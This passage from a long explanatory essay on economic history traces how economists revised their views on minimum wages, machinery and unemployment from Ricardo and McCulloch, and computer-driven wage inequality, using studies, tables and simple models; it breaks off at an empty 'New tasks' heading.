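A more serious objection came from David Neumark and William Wascher, who suspected that telephone answers about staffing were unreliable. They used payroll records from fast-food restaurants in the same two states instead, and in 2000 they reported that employment in New Jersey had fallen by about 4% relative to Pennsylvania. Neumark was already disputing earlier studies by Card, Krueger and Lawrence Katz in 1993, according to Reason's *Taking a Hike* (1993), and has remained the most persistent critic of their side.

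A lobbying group financed by the restaurant industry had collected some of those records. In their reply, published the same year, Card and Krueger used government employment records, which covered far more restaurants. They found little or no effect on employment, and possibly a small gain. They traced much of the disagreement to Pennsylvania, where a single franchise owner had supplied all the Burger King payroll data.

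The federal minimum wage increases of 1996 and 1997 provided a second test. They raised pay in Pennsylvania but hardly affected New Jersey, which already had a higher minimum. If minimum wages destroyed fast-food jobs, fast-food employment in Pennsylvania should have fallen relative to New Jersey, but Card and Krueger found no sign that it had.

After this exchange, it was hard to maintain either that New Jersey had lost many jobs or that it had gained as many as the first survey suggested. Much of the revision in economists' views in the 1990s was therefore a response to an estimated job gain whose size did not hold up, although later data supported the survey's main conclusion that job losses were small or absent.

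### Did journals prefer job losses?

After one careful study found no job losses, economists had to explain why so many earlier studies had found them. Card and Krueger suggested in 1995 that journals had favoured papers that reported job losses.

Card and Krueger's test used the t-ratio, an estimate divided by its standard error. Researchers usually call a result significant if this ratio is at least about 2. When an effect is real and steady, four times as much data should roughly double the ratio. Later studies of national teenage employment had many more years of data than early ones, so their ratios should have been clearly larger. Card and Krueger found that the ratios were no larger and, if anything, tended to be smaller.

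One possible reason is that researchers tried different methods until the ratio reached 2, or that papers with lower ratios went unpublished. Another is that the effect itself had shrunk, because inflation steadily reduced the real value of the federal minimum wage in the 1980s.

In 2009 Hristos Doucouliagos and Tom Stanley found a related pattern in 64 American studies. The most precise estimates clustered near zero, and the imprecise ones were mostly negative, although chance alone should have scattered them on both sides of zero. After correcting for the missing positive results, they found little or no effect on employment.

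Opponents of minimum wages often cite a count by Neumark and Peter Shirley, who asked researchers for their preferred estimates. The Cato Institute reports that 79.3% of the American papers since 1992 found a negative effect on jobs. The Economic Policy Institute finds that 90% of high-quality studies show higher wages without a meaningful rise in unemployment. Both could be roughly right, because the first count treats a tiny job loss as negative and the second treats it as harmless. The first figure would be too high if journals still preferred negative results, and the second depends on who decides which studies are high quality.

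### From two states to every border

In 2010 Arindrajit Dube, William Lester and Michael Reich applied the New Jersey method to the whole country by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. They found no relationship between minimum wages and restaurant employment, which made it much less likely that the first result was peculiar to two states in one year.

In *What's Across the Border?* (2026), Jha, Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez argue that two adjoining counties may not belong to the same local economy. They instead looked at commuting zones that cross state lines, compared the parts on either side, and found that restaurant jobs did fall when the minimum wage rose. In *Restaurant Employment, Minimum Wages, and Border Discontinuities* (2024), Dube, Reich and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of the paper that this result came from the 1990s, when minimum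 wage increases were few and small and employment on the two sides of a border was already diverging.

In a 2019 paper, Doruk Cengiz, Dube, Attila Lindner and Ben Zipperer studied 138 increases in state minimum wages between 1979 and 2016 by counting jobs at each level of pay. When the minimum rises to $10, jobs at $9 should disappear. If employers have raised the workers' pay, extra jobs will appear at $10 or slightly more; otherwise, the jobs have been lost. The four economists compared the number of jobs missing from the $4 range below the new minimum with the number of extra jobs between the minimum and $5 above it.

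In one version of their analysis, the jobs missing below the new minimum came to 1.69% of total employment and the extra jobs above it to 1.66%, so almost every job that disappeared had reappeared at a higher wage. This estimate is more convincing than one for all teenagers or all restaurants, because it measures losses in the jobs that the law directly affects.

### The challenge of 2026

Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez (2026), in *Modern Difference-in-Differences, Same Old Answer*, reanalyzed the data Cengiz and his co-authors had used, but changed several parts of the method. Cengiz and his co-authors had divided employment by each state's current population. If a minimum wage drives people out of a state, employment and population both fall, so the ratio can hide the lost jobs. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez used a fixed population instead. They also included jobs at all levels of pay, because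 a restaurant that closes also lays off its managers.

| Average change after an increase | States weighted by population | All states weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| All jobs, current population | −0.1% | +0.1% |
| All jobs, fixed population | −0.6% | −1.3% |
| Restaurant jobs, current population | −0.9% | −0.9% |
| Restaurant jobs, fixed population | −1.4% | −1.6% |

The losses in total employment look too large for the minimum wage to have caused all of them. Jobs that paid at least $5 an hour more than the new minimum make up almost two-thirds of the 1.3% in the last column. Some firms do close, but it is hard to see why well-paid jobs would suffer more than badly paid ones. Something else may have been slowing growth in those states. City Journal's *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), which describes the paper as important, asks whether many people leave a state because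 its minimum wage rises or because of problems such as the cost of housing.

In some of the new estimates, employment also began to fall before the minimum wage rose. Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez attribute this to earlier increases in the same states. When they kept only increases at least five years apart, the early decline disappeared and the estimated job losses grew. City Journal reports that the economist Jonathan Roth has suggested the problem may be more fundamental.

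The restaurant results are harder to dismiss because they are negative in every version, including those that use current population, as Cengiz and his co-authors did. An economist who was confident in 2019 that minimum wages don't reduce employment should now be less sure about restaurants, though a loss of around 1% is still much smaller than the old textbooks suggest.

### How high is too high?

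Most of this evidence concerns modest increases, and governments have since made much larger ones. When Germany had just introduced a national minimum wage, The Economist's *A global movement toward much higher minimum wages is dangerous* already warned that it would be reckless to assume large increases were safe because small ones seemed to be. It noted that the German minimum came to 62% of median pay in the poorer east.

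In November 2025 The Economist returned to the subject in *How high is too high?* (2025), under the headline "Economists get cold feet about high minimum wages". *最低賃金引き上げに関するthe Economistの記事* (2025), a Japanese summary, lists the research behind it. Studies of Seattle found that a large increase raised hourly pay but reduced hours and new hiring. Erik Hurst and colleagues (2023) concluded that low-income workers would lose in the long run, as firms gradually replace them. David Berger and colleagues (2024) put the best level for the United States at about $8. The last two results come largely from models, so they depend on assumptions about how firms respond over many years. These results are a reason for caution, but they do not show that existing high minimums have reduced employment.

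Lise and Nath found in *Minimum Wages and Labor Markets in the Twin Cities* that large minimum wage increases in Minneapolis and Saint Paul substantially reduced employment in restaurants, retail and health, even after accounting for the pandemic and civil unrest.

California provided a bigger test in April 2024, when it raised the minimum wage for workers at large fast-food chains from $16 to $20. *More Evidence on the Minimum Wage* (2025) quotes an estimate by Jeffrey Clemens and colleagues that the state's fast-food employment fell by 2.7%, or about 18,000 jobs, relative to the rest of the country in the year to September 2024.

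*Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (Dube, 2026) gives 32 estimates of the percentage change in jobs for each 1% increase in pay, ranging from −0.29 to +0.26. If average fast-food pay rose by 10%, the effect on jobs would be between a 2.9% loss and a 2.6% gain, so Dube's most negative estimate is close to Clemens's. The two sides disagree more about which comparison to trust than about the data.

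Dube also found that workers became much less likely to leave their jobs. Monopsony implies this, because an employer that pays more keeps its staff and has fewer vacancies to fill. Belman and Wolfson (2014), in *What Does the Minimum Wage Do?*, reviewed earlier studies and found some evidence that hiring and departures both decline after a minimum wage increase, so jobs become harder to find for people without work, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

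A higher minimum wage can also hurt workers and customers in ways that job counts miss. Restaurant managers and owners in California told researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that they had raised menu prices and cut hours and benefits, Fortune (2026) reports. Reich objected that the interviews lacked quantitative evidence. He and his co-authors found almost no effect on prices. *Do minimum wages kill jobs?*, by Wiltshire, McPherson and colleagues, puts the price increase at eight cents on a $4 hamburger.

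### Why monopsony had to wait

Joan Robinson set out the theory of monopsony in 1933, but economists long treated it as a curiosity, despite some evidence for it. In the middle of the century, labour economists surveyed factories and found that employers in the same town paid different wages for similar work, which should not happen in a competitive market. But as Dube explained in an interview with Krugman, sceptics could reply that the better-paying factories simply hired better workers. Researchers could not refute that until they had records linking individual workers to their employers.

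Most economists also had no need for monopsony theory, because the competitive model predicted that minimum wages would reduce employment and the published studies supported that prediction. The old theory became useful as an explanation only after natural experiments produced different results.

Economists also had to be willing to believe those experiments. Card told Zipperer that labour economics students in the 1970s learned models and statistical methods but hardly discussed the tables of results. Then Robert LaLonde, a Princeton student, showed that small changes to the standard methods produced very different answers. Krueger subscribed to the New England Journal of Medicine, where every article described its research design. Card remembered saying, "I don't think my papers have a research design." By the time the New Jersey study appeared, many younger labour economists trusted a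 simple comparison more than an elaborate model.

Economists' views on theory also changed in the AEA survey. Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez found that the share of respondents who disagreed that the competitive model was generally more useful than models of imperfect competition rose from 34% in 1990 to 54% in 2020–21. Changing values may have contributed to this shift, because support for a more equal distribution of income rose from 68% to 86% over the same period.

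Some economists changed their minds quickly. Steven Landsburg's 2002 textbook referred to "overwhelming empirical evidence" that minimum wages cause unemployment, as quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *What Do Economists Think about the Minimum Wage?* Two years later, Landsburg wrote in Slate that recent American studies had failed to find significant job losses, according to *The new consensus on minimum wages* (John Q, 2004).

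### Why the revision is still partial

Wren-Lewis (2019), in *Views on the minimum wage show economics to be an inexact science*, sees this history as proof that economists respond to evidence, since theory alone would have kept nearly all of them believing that minimum wages reduce employment. He adds that, because some studies still find job losses, economists can also keep the basic theory or let their politics decide their view.

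The evidence allows them to do so. Critics of the China research reduced its estimate by about half but still found a loss of factory jobs. The minimum wage's effect on jobs is close to zero, so reasonable changes of method can turn a finding of no effect into a finding of a loss. The 2026 reanalysis estimates a change of −0.1% in all jobs, with a margin of error from a loss of 0.9% to a gain of 0.6%. A result that imprecise should not change anyone's view much. The border studies and the 2019 study also share authors and use the same history of state increases, so they are only partly independent.

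The AEA statement is also too vague for the current debate because it does not specify the level of the minimum wage, and the levels economists have in mind have risen a great deal. An economist who fully accepts the evidence on modest increases might still agree "with proviso" when thinking of a minimum of $15 or $20. Michael Greenstone of Chicago told the Clark Center in 2013, when the proposal was $9, that the evidence "pretty decisively shows no employment effect". In 2021, when it was $15, he was uncertain, because no existing study had covered so large an increase.

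## Machinery and unemployment, from Ricardo to the 1966 US automation commission

David Ricardo, one of the founders of modern economics, changed his mind about machinery without citing new data, unlike the economists who later changed theirs about the minimum wage. In 1819 he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024, *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*). Two years later he withdrew that view in a new chapter in the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, writing that replacing workers with machines was "often very injurious" to the workers.

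Ricardo had believed that machines harmed workers only while the workers were changing trades. He imagined a machine that lets the same number of people make four times as many stockings, when customers want only twice as many. Half the stocking makers then lose their jobs. But their employer still has the capital from which he paid them, so he hires them to make something else.

### Ricardo's machine

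By 1821 Ricardo had seen a flaw in this argument. An employer who has put that capital into a machine may no longer be able to pay wages with it.

In Ricardo's example, a capitalist who is both a farmer and a manufacturer has £20,000, made up of £7,000 in buildings and tools and £13,000 in food and necessities that support his workers for a year. The workers produce £15,000 of new food and necessities. He keeps £2,000 as profit, 10% of his capital, and starts the next year with £13,000 again. Then he has half his workers build a machine.

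| | Ordinary year | Year he builds the machine | Every year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages he can pay | £13,000 | £13,000 | £5,500 |
| Food and necessities produced | £15,000 | £7,500 | £7,500 |
| Value of machine built | none | £7,500 | none |
| Profit | £2,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

Nobody loses a job while the machine is being built. But at the end of that year the employer has only £7,500 of food and necessities. After taking his profit, he has £5,500 left for wages. If each worker is paid £13 a year, he can employ 423 people instead of 1,000.

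The capitalist is no poorer. He has £7,000 of buildings and tools, a £7,500 machine and £5,500 for wages, which still adds up to £20,000. His remaining workers and the machine need to produce only £7,500 a year to replace their wages and pay his £2,000 profit. If the machine makes goods cheaper, that profit will also buy more than before. Ricardo said his mistake had been to assume that the country's total output would rise whenever profits and rents rose.

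The result depends on how the capitalist pays for the machine. If he had saved his whole profit for just under four years, he could have built it and kept the full £13,000 for wages. Ricardo conceded that inventions usually arrive gradually and are paid for from new savings, not from money already used for wages. He also thought cheaper goods would help capitalists save more, which would soon allow them to employ as many people as before. If the capitalist in the example saved half his profit every year and earned 10% on it, he would need about seven years to replace the lost wages.

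Ricardo changed his mind about who could lose from machinery, but he still opposed discouraging its use because he thought capital would then go abroad and employ no British workers.

### Did events persuade him?

Ricardo had already heard a similar argument in 1817, when John Barton, who had written a pamphlet on the condition of the labouring classes, told him that machinery could reduce the demand for labour. Ricardo rejected the idea. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore think that events probably persuaded him, above all the poverty of handloom weavers, who wove cotton cloth, mostly at home. Ricardo entered Parliament in 1819 and sat on a committee on poor relief. A research summary from the MIT Stone Center (2026) presents this explanation as fact, but according to the more cautious paper it draws on, nobody has found the moment when he changed his mind.

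The dates fit this explanation only loosely, because Ricardo kept his old view through most of the weavers' decline. Their average weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, yet in March 1820 he was still arguing in a letter that machinery would not reduce the demand for labour, according to Ishii's *J. R. McCulloch on the Effect of Machinery* (2018). The weavers' distress may have made him more willing to reconsider, but his published argument is pure reasoning and mentions a cotton manufacturer only as a hypothetical.

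### McCulloch's reply

Ricardo had sent that letter to John Ramsay McCulloch, a Scottish economist who had just written that investment in machinery at first lowers wages. Ricardo answered that the problem would correct itself, because lower wages would give other employers less reason to buy machines. Partly in response, McCulloch published a full defence of machinery in 1821, while Ricardo was coming to think that machines could hurt workers.

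McCulloch imagined a machine that lets a tenth of the workers make the same amount of cotton cloth, so that the price of cloth falls by nine-tenths. Suppose 100 workers had been making £1,000 of cloth a year. Ten of them can now make the same cloth, which sells for £100. If customers buy ten times as much cloth, all 100 workers keep their jobs. If customers buy no more than before, they have £900 left to spend on other things, such as furniture, and the 90 displaced workers can find jobs making those. Economists call this argument the compensation theory, because it holds that the jobs machines create make up for those they remove.

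In his chapter, Ricardo asked who would buy the extra goods. A farmer grows corn to exchange for cloth, and the clothier uses the corn to feed his workers. Once a machine replaces most of those workers, the clothier needs less corn, so the farmer can buy less cloth, and the output of both goods can fall.

Ricardo and McCulloch were partly describing different machines. McCulloch's machine keeps output at least as high as before, and Ricardo agreed that every class gains if a machine raises output enough. In Ricardo's example, output halves. McCulloch attacked this fall in output in letters to Ricardo in June 1821, because he assumed that competition always leads producers to make as much as possible. Neither had figures to show which kind of machine was more common.

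Later economists mostly took McCulloch's side. Knut Wicksell, a Swedish economist, and others objected that Ricardo's result was inconsistent with an efficient market, because if idle people could produce something of value, somebody should be willing to hire them at some wage. Paul Samuelson replied in the 1980s that these critics had misread Ricardo, and praised the chapter for undermining the ideology of laissez-faire. Even if everybody could find work at some wage, that wage could be low enough to leave many of them very poor.

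### Spinners and weavers

The cotton industry gave economists reason both to trust machines and to fear them. Early in the eighteenth century, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut that to 300. Some people who had spun at home lost their work, and there were riots in 1779. But cheap yarn created a boom in weaving, which was easy to learn and needed little equipment, and many former spinners took it up. Acemoglu and Johnson quote the historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, who thought this example led many economists to expect every new machine to bring "a similarly painless process".

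Weaving turned out differently, though job counts would not have shown it. The number of handloom weavers rose from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their pay fell by more than half. A parliamentary committee later calculated that a weaver's weekly income bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 but only 103 pounds around 1820, averaging over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. Cotton factories had only about 11,000 weaving jobs in 1820, and Lancashire, where a disproportionate number of the weavers lived, offered little other work. Like the furniture workers who stayed in North Carolina, most of them stayed where they were.

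Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for the fall in handloom weavers' pay, but their own figures suggest it was only part of the cause before 1820. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, and the early ones were hardly faster than a handloom. The arrival of tens of thousands of extra weavers must also have pushed pay down. Machines did far more damage later, as the number of power looms rose to 100,000 by 1833. Only 43,000 handloom weavers remained in 1850.

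### Why the compensation theory became standard

Over a long enough period, the record strongly supports McCulloch. If machines destroyed jobs permanently, two centuries of them should have left most people out of work. According to *Engels' pause* (Allen 2009), British output per worker rose by 90% between 1840 and 1900, and real wages rose by 123%. In the United States, output per hour in the private economy rose by about 80% between 1947 and 1965, while total employment rose by about 22%.

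By the twentieth century economists could name several ways that jobs lost to machinery are replaced. Cheaper goods sell in larger quantities, and customers spend what they save on other things. Owners invest their profits. Growing industries need suppliers, and technology creates new kinds of work, an effect that later theories of automation emphasise. None of these guarantees that displaced workers will get the new jobs, or that the jobs will pay as well or appear soon.

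The history of machinery and unemployment still shapes expert opinion. When asked in May 2026 whether AI would raise unemployment, Aaron Edlin of Berkeley replied that past innovations had not, but "this time could be different" (Chicago Booth Review, *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market*, 2026).

### Engels' pause

British workers waited a long time for those gains. Robert Allen, an economic historian at Oxford, estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12%. From 1800 to 1830 wages did not grow. Allen named this period after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1845 that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. By Allen's estimates, profits rose from about 20% of national income in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the mid-nineteenth.

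Allen's explanation resembles Ricardo's point about savings. New technology made capital more valuable and raised profits. Capitalists saved and invested part of those profits, but it took decades for the country to accumulate enough capital for wages to keep pace with output.

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (2020), Nicholas Crafts, another economic historian, disputes the size and timing of the pause. Allen had used Crafts's earlier growth estimates.

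| Estimate for 1780 to 1840 | Growth |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, newer data used by Crafts | 38% |
| Real wages, the figure Allen quotes | 12% |
| Real wages, using Allen's own price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 46.5% |

The pause almost disappears with the two highest wage estimates. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer those estimates, and Allen argues that even Gregory Clark's figures show wages pausing for part of the period. A gap remains with the other estimates, but it is smaller than the one Allen made famous.

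Crafts also argues that Allen used the wrong prices to calculate the share of income that went to workers. Economists should divide wages by the prices of what workers bought to measure living standards, but they should use the prices of what the country produced to calculate labour's share of national income. The two sets of prices diverged because workers spent much of their pay on food, while British factories made ever cheaper cotton for export. Calculated with output prices, labour's share fell from 61% in 1770 to 56% in 1800 and then recovered to about 60% by 1860. Profits gained mainly at the expense of landlords' rents.

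On these figures, wages grew slowly mostly because productivity did. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only about 13% of workers, and steam power contributed almost nothing to growth before 1830. Population was also growing fast, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages sharply.

Crafts's revision weakens the claim that machines took income from workers as a whole, but in his own table real earnings were only 14% higher in 1830 than in 1770. Machinery did eventually raise wages, though a weaver working in 1810 would probably have died before it happened. Crafts accepts that mechanisation was devastating for the handloom weavers, whose pay in 1830 was little more than a quarter of its 1805 peak.

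### The automation alarm of the 1960s

American unemployment was about 3% at the end of the Korean War in 1953. It then rose and fell with the economy, but it was higher at the end of each boom than at the end of the one before. Computers were beginning to run assembly lines and do office work, and by the mid-1960s the press and the public were in an "automation panic," as the historian Andrew Meade McGee describes in *Confronting Automation*.

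In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with automatic machines. The group argued that cybernation would let the economy produce almost without limit while needing fewer and fewer workers. Since jobs would no longer distribute income, the group said, the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right.

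Many economists, including the president's advisers, thought people were out of work because total spending was growing too slowly. They recommended a tax cut, which Congress passed early in 1964. That August, Congress also set up a commission to study automation. Its 14 members included the heads of IBM and the car workers' union but only two economists: Howard Bowen, who chaired it, and Robert Solow of MIT.

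### What the commission concluded

The commission published *Technology and the American Economy* in February 1966. It rejected the idea that the country was close to "a glut of productivity" that would make paid work obsolete, and summed up its view as "technology eliminates jobs, not work".

Output per hour outside farming had grown by about 2% a year before the end of the Second World War and by 2.5% afterwards. The commission considered this a substantial increase, but not the sharp break that a revolution in automation should have caused.

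It then explained unemployment with arithmetic. If output per hour of work rises 2.8% a year and the labour force grows 1.9%, the economy can produce about 4.7% more each year. Shorter working hours reduce that by 0.3 or 0.4 points, so spending has to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. Output grew 2.4% a year between 1953 and 1960, and unemployment rose. After 1960 growth averaged slightly more than 4.5%, and unemployment fell.

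This calculation alone cannot show that weak demand was the problem, because output would also grow slowly if employers could not find workers with the right skills. Some people feared that new technology needed educated workers and would leave the rest without jobs. But when spending rose, unemployment fell most among the least educated. If a lack of skills had been the problem, the extra spending should have created jobs mainly for graduates.

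| Education | Unemployment before | Unemployment after |
|---|---|---|
| Eight years of school or less | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| High school only | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| College degree | 1.5% | 1.4% |

These 1965 figures from the commission are the best evidence against the alarm. The commission compared the labour market to a queue, with the workers employers like best at the front. Employers hire further down the queue when demand is strong, but when it is weak they can insist on a diploma even for jobs that do not need one.

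Unemployment fell from 5.0% in August 1964, when Johnson signed the law creating the commission, to 3.8% when the commission reported, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2014). The commission acknowledged that the Vietnam War had helped. War spending raises demand, as a tax cut does, so this fits the economists' diagnosis. But the army also takes young men out of the labour market, as Ricardo had observed of earlier wars, and this may explain some of the fall.

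The economists who resisted the alarm were right about total employment in the decade the commission had to consider. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected for the commission that employment would rise from 70 million in 1964 to 89 million in 1975 if demand stayed strong. It was about 86 million in 1975, despite a deep recession.

### The horses' commission

A reviewer in The New York Review of Books in December 1966 thought the commission had avoided the harder problem. The reviewer wrote that Ricardo had been "entirely right" in principle, and used horses as an example. The number of horses in the United States grew until about 1910, when 20 million were at work. Their hours were getting shorter and their rations larger. In 1907, a commission on the future of horses could have projected these trends and promised steady employment. Then cars, trucks and tractors replaced them, and in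 the reviewer's view no amount of government spending would have saved their jobs.

The comparison with horses shows that past growth in employment does not guarantee future growth. If machines can do nearly everything more cheaply than people, extra spending will go to machines. Ricardo wrote in a letter of 1821 that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work. But machines were far from able to do that in 1966, and people can retrain more easily than horses can. The reviewer was mainly concerned with the distribution of income. Horses would have done well if they had owned shares, and people who live by their wages might one day need political power to keep their portion of what machines produce.

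### What nobody measured

The commission recognized that many workers could be harmed even when the national totals looked good. An average of 3.9 million Americans were unemployed in 1964, but 14.1 million were unemployed at some point during the year. Roughly 5 to 7 million of them, between a third and a half, had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. State unemployment rates ranged from 2.9% to 7.9%, and the rate among nonwhite workers was 9.8%, about twice the rate for whites.

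Some of the heaviest job losses were in mining and farming. Employment in coal mining fell by 46% between 1947 and 1954. In a personal introduction separate from the official report, Bowen called Appalachia "evidence of our failure to cope" with such losses. The number of farmers and farmworkers fell from 8.2 million in 1947 to 4.8 million in 1964. Many of those who left were Black Southerners with little schooling, who moved to cities just as factories there were cutting unskilled jobs. The commission wrote that too many of them had exchanged rural poverty for an urban ghetto.

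The commission recommended public jobs for people no employer would hire, a minimum income for families, and help for those who wanted to leave declining areas. But it could not estimate how much a typical displaced miner lost or for how long, because there was no good measure of the distress displacement caused. Its figures showed jobs by industry and occupation and did not follow the people who had held them. A miner who found work as a night watchman at half the pay counted as employed, as the handloom weavers of 1820 would have. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan did not publish their study of displaced workers in Pennsylvania until 27 years later.

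## Computers and robots, 1990 to 2020

By the late 1980s American economists worried more about what jobs paid than about whether machines would leave enough of them. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992) reported that the weekly wages of young male college graduates rose by about 30% between 1979 and 1987 relative to those of young men who had gone no further than high school. Many economists blamed computers. Over the next thirty years they more than once reworked their explanation of how machines affect workers, but their views on total employment changed much less.

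### The race between education and technology

Graduates' relative pay had risen even though there were far more of them, which would normally lower their pay. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had noticed the same thing in the Netherlands. In 1974 he described it as a race between new technology, which raises the demand for educated workers, and schools and colleges, which raise the supply (Autor 2022, *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*). The pay gap widens when demand grows faster than supply and narrows when supply grows faster.

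Katz and Murphy turned this idea into an equation and fitted it to American data for 1963 to 1987:

log(graduate wage ÷ high-school wage) = (1 ÷ σ) × [D − log(graduate labour ÷ high-school labour)]

- σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily employers can replace one group with the other. If σ is large, a big change in the number of graduates barely affects their relative pay.
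- D is the relative demand for graduates. Nobody can observe it directly, so Katz and Murphy assumed that it grew at a constant rate.

They estimated that growing demand alone would have raised graduates' relative wage by about 3.3% a year, and that each 1% increase in their relative supply lowered it by about 0.7%, which makes σ about 1.4. The relative wage therefore stays constant if the supply of graduates grows about 4.7% a year faster than that of other workers. It falls by about 1% a year if supply grows 6% faster, and rises by about 1.2% a year if supply grows only 3% faster.

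The supply of college graduates grew rapidly in the 1970s, partly because young men could defer the Vietnam draft by enrolling in college, and more slowly in the 1980s. Among people in their first five years of work, college graduates earned 61% more than high-school graduates in 1969, 44% more in 1979 and 82% more in 1987.

The equation accounted for about half of the variation in the premium and fit the data worst around 1980. Katz and Murphy were wary of an estimate based on 25 yearly observations that were not independent of one another. But Goldin and Katz (2007), in *The Race between Education and Technology*, extended the analysis back to 1890 and again found that supply mattered a great deal. Slower growth in the number of college workers from about 1980 was a major reason for the later surge in their pay.

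The evidence on demand was weaker, because Katz and Murphy's equation contained no measure of computers. Anything else that favoured graduates a little more each year would have produced the same trend. They suspected technology because most of the shift towards educated workers took place within industries and occupations. The same kind of evidence led trade economists to doubt that imports had caused inequality.

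### Pencils, timing and low-paid jobs

In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that Americans who used a computer at work earned 10% to 15% more than similar people who did not. In 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found a similar premium in Germany, but also found that workers who used pencils or sat down to work earned more. Using a pencil was unlikely to have raised their pay, so the likelier explanation was that employers gave desks, pencils and computers to people whose skills already earned them good pay.

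In 2002 David Card and DiNardo made a more general case against the computer explanation. American wage inequality rose fastest in the early 1980s, when personal computers were new and rare. It levelled off in the 1990s, while computers and the internet spread through offices. The fall in the real value of the minimum wage during the 1980s matched the timing better. The theory also did not explain well why women's pay was catching up with men's, or why the return to a degree had risen mainly for younger workers.

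Supporters could answer that the premium depends on supply as well as demand, so a pause does not prove that computers had stopped mattering. But later data did not support the simple theory. Katz's *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* shows growth in demand for college workers speeding up in the 1980s and then slowing in the 1990s and 2000s. An economist could say that technology favoured graduates less after the 1980s, but unless somebody measures the technology separately, that explanation would fit any path of wages.

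The race model also could not easily explain why some workers' real pay fell, because in its usual form technology makes some workers more productive and harms nobody. Autor reports that between 1979 and 2017 the real weekly earnings of American men fell by 21% for those with only a high-school diploma and by 25% for those without one. Growing scarcity should have raised their pay, since the share of all hours worked by people with no more than a high-school education fell from over 75% in 1963 to less than 40% in 2017. Weaker unions, lower minimum wages and imports may explain part of the fall in earnings, but economists could not use a model in which technology harms nobody to test whether computers also contributed.

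The model also did not predict which jobs were growing. Maarten Goos and Alan Manning found that, since the 1970s, Britain had gained well-paid professional jobs and badly paid service jobs, while middle-wage jobs had declined. If computers simply favoured educated workers, the worst-paid jobs should have declined most.

### A bookkeeper's tasks

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, started from what a computer can do. They called a task routine if a machine could do it by following explicit rules. A bookkeeper in 1970, for example, might copy invoices into a ledger, add up columns and check that the totals match. A programmer can write rules for all of this. The bookkeeper might also work out why a supplier's bill looks wrong and persuade late customers to pay, and nobody at the time knew how to write rules for those tasks.

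A routine task in this sense can be hard for people, as adding a thousand numbers without a mistake is. Driving through city traffic counted as nonroutine, even though most adults can do it.

Their model has one main equation:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1 − β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β, a number between 0 and 1, sets the importance of nonroutine work. The formula adds computers to routine labour because they can replace it, so employers will pay no more for routine work than it would cost to have a computer do it. But it multiplies the two kinds of task, so more computing makes an hour of nonroutine work more valuable.

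If β is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, the pay for a given amount of routine work in the model halves and the pay for nonroutine work doubles. Two bookkeepers can each do one unit of routine work an hour but differ in how well they solve problems.

| | Before | After the price of computing halves |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a unit of routine work | $20 | $10 |
| Pay for a unit of nonroutine work | $20 | $40 |
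| Bookkeeper who can do 0.6 units of nonroutine work an hour | $20, keeping books | $24, solving problems |
| Bookkeeper who can do 0.3 units of nonroutine work an hour | $20, keeping books | $12, solving problems |

Both stop keeping books. One gains 20% and the other loses 40%, even though they had the same job and the same pay.

The task model could also explain the growth of low-paid jobs. Autor gives the example of a hotel cleaner, who has to judge that a soda can on the floor is rubbish but a perfume bottle probably fell there by accident. Computers could not do that work, nor did they make the cleaner much more productive. Clerks and assembly-line workers, in the middle of the pay scale, did many of the tasks that computers could do. Economists call the resulting growth of jobs at both ends of the pay scale polarisation.

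To test the model, Autor, Levy and Murnane combined official descriptions of each occupation's tasks with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work changed little in the 1960s, before computers had spread. It declined from the 1970s, faster in each decade, and mostly in industries that were adopting computers quickly. The decline also appeared among workers with the same level of education, so a better-educated workforce could not be the main cause.

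Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) calculated that changes in tasks explained 60% of the rise in relative demand for college workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that came from changes within occupations whose names stayed the same, which counting the workers in each occupation would have missed.

Polarisation also helped explain one of Card and DiNardo's puzzles. In the 1990s the gap between top and middle pay in America kept growing, but the gap between middle and bottom pay did not. Falling demand for middle-paid jobs should produce roughly this pattern. This is only modest support for polarisation, because the model makes no firm prediction about wages at the bottom. Clerks who lose their jobs may become cleaners and waiters, which would push down pay in those jobs too.

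Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University later got around this problem by following groups of people instead of occupations. According to Autor, they divided Americans into 500 groups by age, sex, education, race and whether they were immigrants, and measured how much routine work each group had done in 1980. The groups that had done the most routine work in industries that then automated it had the worst wage growth from 1980 to 2016. This pattern did not exist between 1950 and 1980. Acemoglu and Restrepo attributed 50% to 70% of the rise in inequality between the groups to automation.

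Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the American labour market is no longer polarising, and that the mix of occupations changed less between 1990 and 2017 than in any earlier period they measured, going back to 1880. The spread of steam power and electricity moved far more people out of their old kinds of work than computers did, although the computer age felt disruptive to people living through it.

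### New tasks

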